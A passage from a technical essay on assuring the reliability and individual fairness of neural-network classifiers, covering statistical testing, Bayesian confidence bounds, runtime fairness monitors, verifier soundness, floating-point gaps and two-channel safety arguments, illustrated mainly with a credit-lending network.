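| 50% | 71% | 94% | 3,270 |
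| 70% | 85% | 97% | 2,329 |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | 830 |

The zero-failure formula requires 2,995 pairs without a failure for the same bound, although its 95% is the confidence level of the procedure rather than a degree of belief in the bound. Good prior evidence can therefore remove the need for most of the testing, but a sceptical assessor would get no reduction.

The initial statement has to be stronger than the final claim. If the assessor is 90% sure that *p* is at most 0.1%, the worst prior puts 90% of the probability at 0.1% and the other 10% just above it. A clean record is almost equally likely at both rates, so the assessor stays 90% sure however long the record is.

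This version of the argument also fails after a single violation. The worst prior could place the whole 90% on a rate of exactly zero. The violation would rule out that rate and leave only rates above 0.1%. To allow for violations, the assessor would have to commit to further assumptions in advance, such as the lowest rate that the network could plausibly achieve.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial belief could come from formal verification. In their example, a verifier proves that the network's answer doesn't change within a small region around each of several known inputs. If these regions cover all but a share ε of the operational profile, the misclassification rate is at most ε, provided the verifier works correctly and every input in a region has the same correct answer. The assessor's degree of belief that these assumptions hold is θ.

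A certified share for individual fairness could serve the same purpose if it is high enough. For the German Credit network GC-3, FairQuant's proof gives ε = 42%, even under the uniform measure, which is too high to support a claim of 0.1%.

Choosing θ is harder than calculating with it, and Zhao and colleagues call the choice an open challenge. Overconfidence is a danger. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, a set of slides for a 2025 workshop, Strigini notes that the expensive analyses behind very low accident probabilities are often wrong.

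### Weighting errors by the operational profile

A failure rate for the whole profile conceals where the failures occur. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide the input space into small cells and estimate the misclassification rate as

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ,

where Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell *i*, and λᵢ is the misclassification rate inside that cell.

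Suppose 90% of a lender's applicants fall in a cell with an error rate of 0.1% and the rest in a cell with an error rate of 2%. The overall rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%. If the second cell's share grows to 40% of applicants, the overall rate rises to 0.86%. The lender can calculate this without testing the network again, as long as the mix of applicants within each cell stays the same.

The method has four steps:

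1. Divide the input space into cells small enough that every input in a cell should have the same right answer. Dong and colleagues choose the size from the smallest distance between data points with different labels.
2. Estimate each cell's probability from operational data, using a smoothing method that spreads each data point over its surroundings.
3. Run the network on random inputs from each cell and count the misclassifications.
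4. Add up the weighted rates and calculate the uncertainty.

They tried it on three artificial datasets with two attributes per input, which they divided into 62,500 cells (250,000 for the dense dataset).

| Dataset | Error on test data | Average over all cells | Weighted by profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

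In the running example, weighting raises the estimate because most errors occur where inputs are common. All three weighted estimates are below the error on test data, one of them by a factor of almost ten. Dong and colleagues take the low cell averages as a sign that the networks are robust.

A less favourable explanation is that many cells contain no data, so the correct answer there is unknown, and the method assumes that the network's most frequent answer in such a cell is correct. If the network misclassifies an entire empty cell, the method therefore records no errors in it. When the test data come from the operational profile, their error rate estimates λ directly, and an assessor should be wary of a much lower figure from the method.

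The upper bounds allow for random variation in the estimates but not for wrong labels. For the running example, the paper gives an estimate of 0.4891% and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899%. That bound follows from the paper's formula only if the variance it lists is really a standard deviation. A test of individual fairness would avoid the labelling problem, but the paper reports none.

Dong and colleagues also note that developers often collect balanced training data, with similar numbers from each class, which doesn't match the operational profile. They add that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Twenty attributes with ten intervals each would give 10²⁰ cells.

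For images, the method compresses each picture to 8 or 16 numbers, estimates the profile in this compressed space, and tests only a random selection of cells. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, one cell took 6.74 seconds, so 10,000 cells would take about 19 hours. The calculation treats errors in the estimated profile as negligible, which is a strong assumption when data are sparse.

Dong and colleagues' first case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that has to recognize six objects, including a pipe and its docking cage. They used a hazard analysis to trace how a misclassification could bring the vehicle too close to equipment, and a fault tree to link the probability of that accident to the misclassification rate. They had no target to measure against, so they propose the performance of human divers and remote operators as a benchmark, but point out that data on it are lacking.

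Adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images to the training data, reduced the estimated misclassification rate for this vehicle. For a real ground vehicle that recognizes five traffic signs, it lowered average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large drop can make a system less reliable overall.

### What an update does to the record

Both the zero-failure formula and conservative Bayesian inference assume a constant failure probability. An update breaks this assumption because the operating record comes from the old version. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a fix for a known fault can introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. They see no remedy except running the new version for a long time without a failure.

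Retraining is a more drastic change than most fixes because it can alter every weight in a network. Frequent updates also limit each version's operating record. If the million devices described earlier receive a new model every 90 days, each version accumulates 90 million hours, which supports a bound of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour at best.

Comparing the two versions can preserve part of the record. If the old network's violation rate is at most 0.1%, and the new network gives both members of a random pair the same classes as before in at least 99.9% of cases, the new violation rate is at most 0.2%. But to establish the 99.9% at 95% confidence, the lender needs 2,995 comparisons without a difference, and the same number of fairness tests on the new network without a violation would give a better bound of 0.1%. Comparison is more useful when right answers are hard to obtain, because it doesn't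 require them.

Zhao and colleagues mention research that extends conservative Bayesian inference to cases where a new version of a system is thought to be better than the one it replaces, which requires the assessor to state joint beliefs about both versions. They also call changes in the operational profile a major challenge for every argument from operating experience.

### Monitoring decisions as they happen

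A lender can also look for violating pairs among its actual decisions. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents Clemont, a tool that stores every decision. When a new applicant is classified, Clemont searches for earlier applicants within a distance ε of the new one who received a different class. If it finds any, it raises an alarm and lists them for a person to examine.

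The simplest search compares the new applicant with everyone in the store, so it slows down as the store grows. A k-d tree is faster when the store is large and applicants have few attributes. It repeatedly splits the stored applicants by their attributes, which lets the search skip whole branches. Rebuilding the tree after each decision would take too long, so Clemont keeps recent applicants in a separate list, checks them one by one, and adds them to the tree at intervals.

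A third method, which uses binary decision diagrams, divides each numerical attribute into intervals of width ε. It first checks whether any earlier applicant fell into the same or neighbouring intervals on every attribute, and calculates exact distances only if one did.

Gupta and colleagues replayed three fairness datasets through the monitors:

| Dataset | Decisions | k-d tree, time per decision | Decision diagrams, time per decision |
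|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 0.30 ms | 0.74 ms |
| COMPAS | 6,200 | 0.49 ms | 4.50 ms |
| Census income | 48,800 | 1.21 ms | 5.38 ms |

Memory use was between 220 and 360 megabytes. The simple search was faster still, because these datasets are small. The monitor needs only inputs and outputs, so the computing resources it needs don't depend on the size of the network. Gupta and colleagues also ran it on image classifiers with more than 350 million parameters. Among six ordinary networks for the fairness datasets, the share of decisions that triggered an alarm ranged from zero to 55.4%.

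An alarm proves that the network violates the global rule. Gupta and colleagues show that a run can produce no alarms even if the network has violating pairs. Such a run establishes only that no two people in the store form a violating pair.

The monitor can miss violations because it detects one only when both members of a pair apply. In the earlier example, two of 1,000 pairs of applicants are violating. If 100 of these 2,000 people apply at random, the chance that they include both members of a violating pair is about 0.5%. A tester who ran the network on 100 complete pairs chosen at random would have a 19% chance of finding a violation. A lender also can't use the number of monitored decisions in the zero-failure formula, because most applicants may have no similar counterpart in the store.

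The alarm also comes late, since the lender may have refused the first person months before the second one applies. For the exact form of individual fairness, a lender could run the network twice before each decision, once with the applicant's real data and once with the protected attribute changed, and refer the case to a person if the classes differ. For the form with a tolerance, two runs aren't enough, because the lender would have to check everyone nearly identical to the applicant, which requires a local proof for each decision.

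## Why a proof still leaves doubt

Unlike samples and operating records, a successful proof rules out all failures, but only for the network model, property and set of inputs it covers. Before relying on a proof, a lender has to ask whether the property is the one it wants, whether all its applicants fall within the input set, whether the verifier works correctly, and whether the program in service behaves like the model.

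### A property that permits discrimination

As noted earlier, a lender can satisfy the exact form of individual fairness at once by deleting the protected attribute from the network's inputs. The network then computes some function *g* of the other attributes alone, so

*f*(*a*, *s*) = *g*(*a*) = *f*(*a*, *s*′) for all *a*, *s* and *s*′.

This holds whatever *g* is, including when *g* discriminates. Suppose a town has two postcodes, north and south, and two ethnic groups of equal size. In group A, 80% of people live in the north, and in group B, 80% live in the south. A network that doesn't receive ethnicity approves everyone in the north and refuses everyone in the south. It approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, yet it has no violating pair, because changing an applicant's ethnicity changes neither the postcode nor the decision. Postcode is a proxy here, an attribute that carries much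 of the information in the deleted one. A guess at an applicant's group based on postcode would be right 80% of the time.

Demographic parity would expose the problem, since the ratio of the approval rates is only 0.25. The lender could also treat postcode as a protected attribute, so that the members of a pair may differ in postcode too. But that rules out any use of postcode, even where it helps to predict repayment, and the lender would have to do the same for every other proxy it could think of. A verifier can't decide how far to go, because that is a judgement about what fairness requires.

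A mistake in writing down the property can also make a proof worthless. If someone enters a minimum age of 100 and a maximum of 18, no applicant meets the constraints, so the solver finds no counterexample and every network passes. Rushby points out that anything can be proved from an inconsistent specification, and that finding an example that satisfies all the constraints rules out inconsistency. He also recommends "challenging" a specification by trying to prove statements that should follow from it and statements that should not. For instance, a lender could run its check on a network built to discriminate by postcode. If that network passes, the property is too weak.

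Requirements can be wrong even when every component meets them. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) describe an Airbus A340 that lost two engines on a flight from Hong Kong to London in 2005, although some of its tanks still held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the aircraft used whichever it rated healthier. That computer gave the right commands, but a fault stopped it from sending them, and the health rating didn't allow for this. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer discarded its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. An engineer could have proved that each computer met its requirements without preventing the loss of the engines.

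### Inputs outside the proof

Suppose a fairness proof covers people who have spent between 0 and 60 years at their current address, and the application form records −1 if someone leaves the question blank. The proof does not apply to anyone who left it blank. If these people make up 0.4% of applicants, the violation rate could be as high as 0.4%, even if everything else about the proof is right. This doubt is easy to reduce, because a program can compare each application with the ranges the proof covers and send the exceptions to a person.

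For images, the gap between the proof and reality can be much wider. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a set of problems called MetaRoom, in which a robot has to recognize indoor objects while its camera moves. Its example movements are a shift of 0.01 millimetres and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. A real robot's camera surely moves much further, so solving every problem in the set would still leave most of its movements uncovered.

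### Errors in the verifier

Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on the counterexample, but there is no equally simple way to check a report that the property holds. In the 2023 competition, the team behind Marabou, the solver that Athavale and colleagues used for their fairness proofs, reported proofs for every problem in one set. No other team found a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

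Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) developed *SoundnessBench* to catch verifiers that wrongly report that a property holds. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify certain inputs chosen in advance and to classify everything nearby correctly. Strong search methods failed to find 206 of these counterexamples, so a verifier couldn't easily find them by chance. But because the researchers had planted them, they knew that "holds" was the wrong verdict in each case.

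| Verifier | False "holds" verdicts | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 7 or 10, depending on settings | Two with average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 4 or 10, depending on settings | The same two |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | One with a tanh function, two vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | None (doesn't support vision transformers) |
| PyRAT | 0 | None (doesn't support vision transformers) |

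An average-pooling layer replaces each small window of values with their average. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both rely on a library called auto_LiRPA, which gave wrong bounds for these layers unless the windows sat exactly side by side. Its developers have since fixed the error. A lender that had run both tools would have learned very little from their agreement, because they shared the faulty code. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in its interaction with a commercial solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

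None of the tools gave a false verdict for a fully connected ReLU network, the type used in most of the fairness proofs described earlier. Zhou and colleagues also made their test cases unusually hard, so these counts don't measure how often verifiers are wrong in ordinary use. The 2025 competition offers some evidence on that, with 62 incorrect results in the main track, 55 of them from a single tool, SobolBox. The organizers' count includes violations that a tool reported without a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems with no incorrect results.

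A more general remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof in a form that a separate program can check. Kaulen and colleagues call this a long-term goal for the competition. The checker can be far simpler than the verifier because it doesn't have to search for anything. Rushby gives the example of HOL Light, a theorem prover whose core has about 400 lines of code. A stronger version of HOL Light has proved that core sound.

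### Real numbers and stored numbers

Most proofs treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers usually work in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0, because the format cannot store 2²⁴ + 1 (16,777,217) exactly. The order of operations can also change the result. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

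How much this matters for a classifier depends on how close its scores are. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied a kind of robustness check that uses a Lipschitz constant *L*, a limit on how fast the winning score's lead can change as the input changes. If the lead is *m*, the class can't change within a distance ε as long as

*m* > *L*ε.

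For example, if the lead is 1.1, *L* = 2 and ε = 0.3, the lead can fall by at most 0.6, so the check succeeds. *L* is usually an overestimate, which leaves some slack that might absorb any rounding errors.

A proof doesn't always leave doubt in practice, but it can when it assumes exact arithmetic and the computer rounds its calculations. Murray took a checking program that other researchers had formally verified for exact arithmetic, ran it on three image classifiers, and found certified inputs with a differently classified neighbour. These neighbours were at distances of about two millionths or less, while researchers normally test these classifiers at distances between 0.141 and 0.3. At the normal distances, a search among ordinary images found no false certificates. But in networks whose weights Murray had altered to magnify rounding errors, up to 7.9% of the certificates for ordinary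 test images were false, although the networks kept nearly all their accuracy.

Murray's own method subtracts an allowance for rounding from the lead before comparing it with *L*ε. It certifies slightly fewer inputs on most of the networks tested. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the Python program that applies it is unverified, so a user still has to trust that code.

Rounding probably matters to a lender that trained its own network only when an applicant's scores are almost tied, but a lender that bought its network has more reason to worry about it.

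### The network in service

Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers analyse the wrong network, a theoretical one instead of the one deployed. The deployed network's output depends on the hardware, the number format and the order in which the machine adds numbers, which can vary from run to run on parallel hardware. They prove that a verifier that is sound for the theoretical network can be unsound for the deployed one. They also built networks that behave well in theory but badly in a particular environment, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them.

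An attacker needs to know the environment to exploit this, but smaller differences arise by accident. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the results a second time, accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by no more than one part in a million. This raised the number of incorrect results in the main track from 62 to 495. SobolBox alone had 382 proofs that changed from correct to incorrect under the looser rule.

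Varying the order of additions could affect even a network that never receives the protected attribute. If an applicant's class scores are almost tied, two runs on identical data might give different classes. The algebra above guarantees equal outputs only if *g* always returns the same output for the same input.

The network is also just one step in the lender's process. Other software may convert currencies, fill in missing values and pass some applications to a fraud check. If the fraud check uses the applicant's sex, the lender's decisions can violate individual fairness even though the network never does. Rushby considers the most significant kind of incompleteness in formal verification to be the gap between what engineers analyse and what actually runs. He recommends generating tests from the formal specification and running them on the real platform, because these tests also probe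 the assumptions behind the proof.

### Putting a number on the doubt

Safety targets for whole systems are usually failure rates, while software standards mostly require evidence of correctness, and it isn't obvious how such evidence supports a claim about failure rates. The aviation standard DO-178B, for example, has 57 objectives for software whose failure would be "major" and 65 for software whose failure would be "hazardous". The tolerable rates for these failures are about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷ per hour, respectively. Rushby asks why meeting eight more objectives should make failures a hundred times rarer.

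His answer, which builds on an idea of Littlewood's, is that the extra work makes it more likely that the software has no faults at all. An assessor can express the remaining doubt as a probability of imperfection, which is P(faulty) in the formula given earlier. On the cautious assumption that faulty software always fails, that formula becomes

P(failure on a random demand) ≤ P(imperfect).

An assessor who puts the probability of imperfection at 1 in 10,000 can therefore claim a probability of failure on demand of at most 1 in 10,000 and compare it with a target. Perfection requires more than meeting a written specification, so the estimate should account for all the doubts described earlier in this section.

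Rushby lists and ranks the main hazards to a formal verification. The examples in the last column apply his list to a fairness proof.

| Hazard | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement is wrong | Left out of the calculation | Exact fairness when postcode is a proxy |
| The formal statement is inconsistent | None, because engineers can rule it out | A minimum age above the maximum |
| The formal statement is incorrect | Largest | The constraints vary marital status instead of sex |
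| The analysis is incomplete | Second | Rounding errors, or a later fraud check |
| The verifier is unsound | A distant third | The pooling error in auto_LiRPA |

Rushby regards wrong requirements as the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems. He sets them aside because he expects verified software to be small and to take its requirements directly from the safety case, so an error there would discredit the whole system and not just the software. The next concern is incorrect formal statements, which are common. When researchers machine-checked a number of specifications written in the formal language Z, they found flaws in most of them. Unsound verifiers worry outsiders most, but Rushby knew of no case in which anyone had relied on a false result from a major verification system.

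For a total probability of imperfection of 1 in 10,000, he suggests allowing about 1 in 100,000 for an unsound verifier and dividing the rest between incorrect statements and incomplete analysis. An equal split would allow 4.5 in 100,000 for each. He thinks assessors could justify about 1 in 10,000 for each, which add up to twice the total, so the figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

The ranking reflects his experience with theorem provers up to 2009, and it needs adjusting for neural networks. Given the results from Zhou and colleagues, a 1 in 100,000 chance of an unsound verifier seems hard to defend unless an independent program has checked the proof. An assessor of fairness also has to consider that the requirement may be wrong, because people disagree about what fairness requires.

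### A backup that may be perfect

A probability of imperfection of 1 in 100 would be far too high for a reactor's only protection system, but it can be very useful in a backup. Littlewood and Rushby developed this idea after one of them worked on the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much software had no faults, so the requirement was a probability of failure on demand of at most 1 in 1,000. The backup system is hard-wired and much simpler, and either system can shut the reactor down.

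Call the complex system channel A and the simple one channel B. Let *p*_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and let *p*_B be the probability that B is imperfect. The protection as a whole fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. A perfect B never fails, so a failure requires A to fail and B to be imperfect. To be safe, assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Then

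P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)
= P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)
= *p*_A × *p*_B.

The last step requires A's failure on this demand to be independent of B's imperfection. B either has a fault or doesn't before the demand arrives, so learning that it has one doesn't change the chance that a randomly chosen demand causes A to fail. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, picture two urns, one containing every demand that could arrive and the other every program that B's developers might have written. The draw from one urn doesn't affect the draw from the other.

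If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system's probability of failure on demand is at most

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000.

Testing the whole system to this level at 95% confidence would take about 300,000 random demands without a failure. For A alone, about 3,000 are enough.

A trained network fits better as channel A than as channel B. Kim and colleagues found a violating pair in every network they tested, so a network used as channel B would have a probability of imperfection with respect to fairness close to 1 and would add almost nothing to the claim. Suppose instead that channel A is a lender's network that treats at most 1 applicant in 1,000 inconsistently, and channel B is a short program that makes the two-run check described earlier and refers any mismatch to a person. If the program has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the probability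 that an applicant receives an inconsistent automatic decision is at most 1 in 100,000.

A second channel can also act when it shouldn't, by shutting down a healthy reactor or referring an application for no reason. Littlewood and Rushby calculate this risk separately, because adding the second channel increases it.

### Why two failure rates don't multiply

If both channels are too complex to be perfect, an assessor has only their two failure rates to work with. Multiplying these rates generally gives the wrong probability that both channels fail, as it did for the three-version programs described earlier, because some demands are harder than others.

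Suppose 1% of demands are hard. Each channel fails on 10% of the hard demands and never on the others, so each has a failure rate of 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Even if the channels fail independently once a hard demand has arrived, they fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1/10,000,

which is 100 times the product of the two rates. In general, the joint probability is

*p*_A × *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

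where *p*_B is now B's failure rate, and θ_A and θ_B are the chances that programs developed like A and B fail on a particular demand. The covariance measures how far the two chances rise and fall together from one demand to the next. In the example it is 0.000099, almost the whole of the joint probability.

Perfection avoids this problem because a perfect B handles every demand correctly, including the hard ones. The proof therefore requires B to be perfect. A low failure rate is not enough, and neither is a proof that B meets its specification, since the specification may be wrong.

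### When doubts about both channels go together

The product bound assumes that the assessor knows *p*_A and *p*_B. In reality, the assessor has only beliefs about them, and these beliefs may be linked. If A fails a test, for example, the assessor may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and so lose confidence in B as well.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the developers understood the problem, in which case *p*_A is 0.0005 and *p*_B is 0.005. If they didn't, the values are 0.0055 and 0.055. The averages are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, as before. But the average of the product is

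0.9 × 0.0005 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.0055 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0000325,

or about 1 in 31,000 instead of 1 in 100,000.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only sound reason for such a link is a cause that could affect both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement or a shared sensor. They give this possibility its own probability *C* and assume that the system is then certain to fail. The bound becomes

*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*_A × *p*_B,

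where *p*_A and *p*_B are now the assessor's average values if there is no common cause. With *C* = 1 in 100,000 and the same two channels, the result is about 1 in 50,000. *C* also limits what better channels can achieve. If *p*_A and *p*_B were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be just over 1 in 100,000. British assessors often refuse to accept claims much below that level for any system. The A340 incident, in which one mistaken idea about computer health disabled both the pumps and the warning, suggests that this caution is reasonable.

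Another reply requires no assumption about how the beliefs are linked. Littlewood and Povyakalo, whose result both papers describe, advise assessors to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% sure that *p*_A is below 1 in 1,000 and 95% sure that *p*_B is below 1 in 100, the chance that at least one claim is false is at most 5% + 5%, or 10%. The assessor can therefore be at least 90% sure that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 demands.

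Zhao and colleagues extend this reply in two ways. They replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability below some very small ε. A reactor protection system might face two demands a year for 50 years, and with ε = 1 in 10,000 it would have a 99% chance of handling all 100. In practice this is almost as good as perfection, and a long record without failures supports it better, since such a record can't distinguish perfect software from software that almost never fails. If *p*_B is now the probability that B isn't quasi-perfect, the bound for known values is

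ε(1 − *p*_B) + *p*_A × *p*_B.

They also calculate the highest average failure probability compatible with an assessor's separate beliefs about each channel. In their example, ε is 10⁻⁷, and the assessor is 95% sure that *p*_A is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% sure that *p*_B is below 10⁻². In the worst case, both beliefs are false at the same time. Nothing then limits how often the channels fail, so the system might fail every time, and the bound is about 5%, which is useless.

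The bound improves dramatically if the assessor is also certain that *p*_A is at most 10⁻³ and *p*_B at most 10⁻¹. It is then

0.95 × (0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁷) + 0.05 × (0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁴) ≈ 5.2 × 10⁻⁶,

or about 1 in 190,000. Almost all of this comes from the second term, where both channels are as bad as the assessor thinks possible. The answer therefore depends mainly on the two limits that the assessor claims to be certain of. If the limit for channel A were 10⁻² instead of 10⁻³, the bound would be almost ten times higher.

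## When a safety argument can rest on each

A safety case can fail because its evidence, though correct, is of the wrong kind. For example, a violation rate offers little assurance against an attacker, and a hospital that wants correct diagnoses gains little from a proof about slightly altered pixels. An assessor can choose between a deterministic and a probabilistic guarantee by considering the requirement, the inputs, the network and the possible harm.

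### Conditions for a deterministic guarantee

| Question | How to check the answer |
|---|---|
| Can someone write the rule down in terms of inputs and outputs? | Ask for the formula, and apply it to a network built to break the rule |
| Can someone state the limits of the input set? | Ask for the limits, and for the program that turns away inputs outside them |
| Can a verifier handle the network? | Ask for a finished run on the network that will go into service |
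| Is a single violation intolerable, or can an adversary choose the input? | Ask what one violation would cost and who could gain from it |

If the answer to any of the questions about the rule, the inputs or the verifier is "no", a proof is not feasible. Whether one is needed depends on the answer to the question about harm.

A safety argument for a network that reads chest X-rays cannot rest on a deterministic guarantee of correct diagnosis, because nobody can define pneumonia as a formula over pixels. A verifier might prove that slightly brightening an image never changes the network's diagnosis, but the hospital mainly wants to know whether the diagnosis is correct.

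A deterministic guarantee is more feasible for a credit network, because individual fairness can be specified in one line, an application form has a limited number of fields with known ranges, and verifiers can handle small networks and tree ensembles. But the verifier may find that the property fails, as it usually does for trained networks. The lender then has to narrow the claim or change the network, for example by removing the protected attribute.

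### Conditions for a probabilistic guarantee

A safety argument can rest on a probabilistic guarantee when the target is a rate high enough to measure, and the assessor knows the operational profile and expects it to stay stable.

Safety standards set target failure rates for whole safety functions but not for software. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, explain that software fails systematically, so the same input in the same state always gives the same result. They still favour a target failure rate for a machine-learning component, because it probably contains undiscovered faults and good methods exist for estimating how often an input will trigger one.

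Engineers derive the component's target by dividing up a target for the whole system with a fault tree. Dong and colleagues list several principles for choosing the system's target. One, from French railway law, requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. A lender could apply the same idea by giving its loan officers pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's sex and measuring how often their answers differ.

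The zero-failure formula shows whether a target misclassification rate is high enough to measure with the available data. At 95% confidence, a lender with 30,000 usable past applications can't support a claimed rate below about 0.01%.

Kläs and colleagues show how other conditions affect the result. Their example is a component that recognizes stop signs on public streets in Germany. It must miss a sign without giving a warning in at most 0.2% of cases, at 99.99% confidence. In slightly simplified form, their bound is

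failure rate ≤ (*t* + *l*)(1 − *d*) + *o*(1 − *g*).

Here *t* is the upper bound from testing, *l* is the share of test images with wrong labels, and *o* is the share of real inputs that fall outside the intended scope. Checks during operation catch a share *d* of the component's failures and a share *g* of the out-of-scope inputs. The table adds these factors one at a time and gives the highest *t* that still meets the target.

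| Factor added | Value | Highest *t* allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | – | 0.20% |
| Use outside the scope, such as a trip to France or a new sign design | *o* = 0.05% | 0.15% |
| A check that catches some missed signs | *d* = 30% | 0.21% |
| A GPS check that detects most trips abroad | *g* = 49.5% | 0.25% |
| Wrong labels | *l* = 0.1% | 0.15% |

With testing alone, the component must miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 test images. If 0.1% of the labels are also wrong, and nothing else changes, it must miss fewer than 64, because each wrong label might hide a missed sign.

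The formula counts every undetected out-of-scope input as a failure. This is strict but reasonable, because nobody can draw a representative sample of all out-of-scope inputs. For the same reason, Kläs and colleagues recommend using advanced out-of-scope detectors but leaving their effect out of the calculation. The calculation can include the GPS check, because developers can estimate its effect from data on where the cars go.

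The confidence level needs a small correction, because the bounds on *t* and *d* each hold with 99.99% confidence and therefore hold together with at least 99.98%. The value of *o* relies partly on expert judgement, which no confidence level covers.

The formula also sets a floor. Even if the component never missed a sign in an unlimited test, the wrong labels and out-of-scope inputs would leave a bound of

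0.1% × 0.7 + 0.05% × 0.505 ≈ 0.095%.

More testing can't support a lower claim, but better labels could. For individual fairness *l* is zero, because the test needs no labels.

### When neither set of conditions is met

If a system meets neither set of conditions, the developer can restrict its use, add a simple safeguard or make a weaker claim.

Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, describe a restriction from earlier research on automated cars. On urban roads with a speed of 70 km/h, the example assumes that the car encounters a pedestrian once in 10,000 hours. When it starts braking from 60 km/h, it has a 5% chance of hitting the pedestrian at 10 to 20 km/h. The mean time between such impacts is therefore

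10,000 / 0.05 = 200,000 hours,

while the target is at least 1,000,000. The car may not drive at 60 km/h on those roads until its performance improves, but it may drive at a lower speed that meets the target.

A lender can turn a partial proof into a complete one by restricting which applications the network decides. FairQuant certified 58% of the domain of the German Credit network GC-3. If the network decides only applications in the certified regions and a person decides the rest, the deterministic guarantee covers every automatic decision. The regions must not depend on the protected attribute, so that two applications differing only in that attribute both go to the network or both go to a person. Whether this is practical depends on how many real applicants fall inside the certified regions.

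A safeguard helps if it is simple enough to check thoroughly and has something safe to fall back on. The program that runs a credit network twice, changing the protected attribute between runs, is that simple and can refer a mismatch to a person. As shown earlier, an assessor can then multiply the network's failure rate by the probability that the safeguard is imperfect. It is hard to think of an equally simple check on an X-ray diagnosis.

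The remaining option is a weaker claim, such as a less demanding target rate. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a new safety warning about a very low risk that people previously accepted without a warning. Even a warning that often fails to appear may be an improvement, provided that operators don't rely on it, so the target can be much less demanding than usual. In such cases, Kläs and colleagues want the developer to meet the target and also to argue that it has avoided and removed faults as far as is reasonably practicable.

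A probabilistic guarantee is weaker than a deterministic one, so a safety argument can rest on it only where the possible error rate is acceptable. A hospital that has tested a network on 500 random scans and found no errors can claim with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most about 0.6%. If that is too high for automatic diagnosis, the network could still offer a second opinion to a doctor who reads every scan.

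### Whether failures at very unlikely inputs matter

The choice between the two guarantees often depends on how much weight an assessor gives to very rare failures. Mangal, Nori and Orso, in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* (2019), suggest that a network might reasonably be called robust if it lacks robustness only at very unlikely inputs, so one counterexample wouldn't be enough to reject it. They argue that real-world inputs come from a random process, so it is natural to judge the network against their distribution. They add that training is also random, which makes correct behaviour over the whole input space highly unlikely.

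Dong and colleagues similarly argue that every practical application has an acceptable level of risk, so it is enough to show that the probability of a violation is below that level. The results on fairness give this view some support, because an assessor who rejected every network with a violating pair would have rejected all 32 that Kim and colleagues tested.

One objection is that attackers look for unlikely inputs. If one input in a million causes a failure and an attacker can run the network 1,000 times a second, random search finds a failure after about 17 minutes on average, and a guided search is probably faster. The attacker can then submit that input repeatedly, so its frequency in ordinary use no longer matters. In lending, a fraudster might look for false details that the network accepts, and a claimant who wants to prove discrimination might search for a violating pair. The objection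 is weaker if outsiders can't run the network freely or if the lender checks the details on the form.

Another objection is that a low average violation rate does not justify inconsistent treatment of an individual. A lender with a million applicants a year and a violation rate of 0.1% treats 1,000 of them inconsistently. It might refuse a woman when it would have approved a man with the same application. The violations may also fall on one small group. If recent immigrants over 70 make up 0.1% of applicants and the network treats all of them, and no one else, inconsistently, the overall rate is still 0.1%. Measuring rates separately for different groups would reveal this, but only if someone thinks of the right groups.

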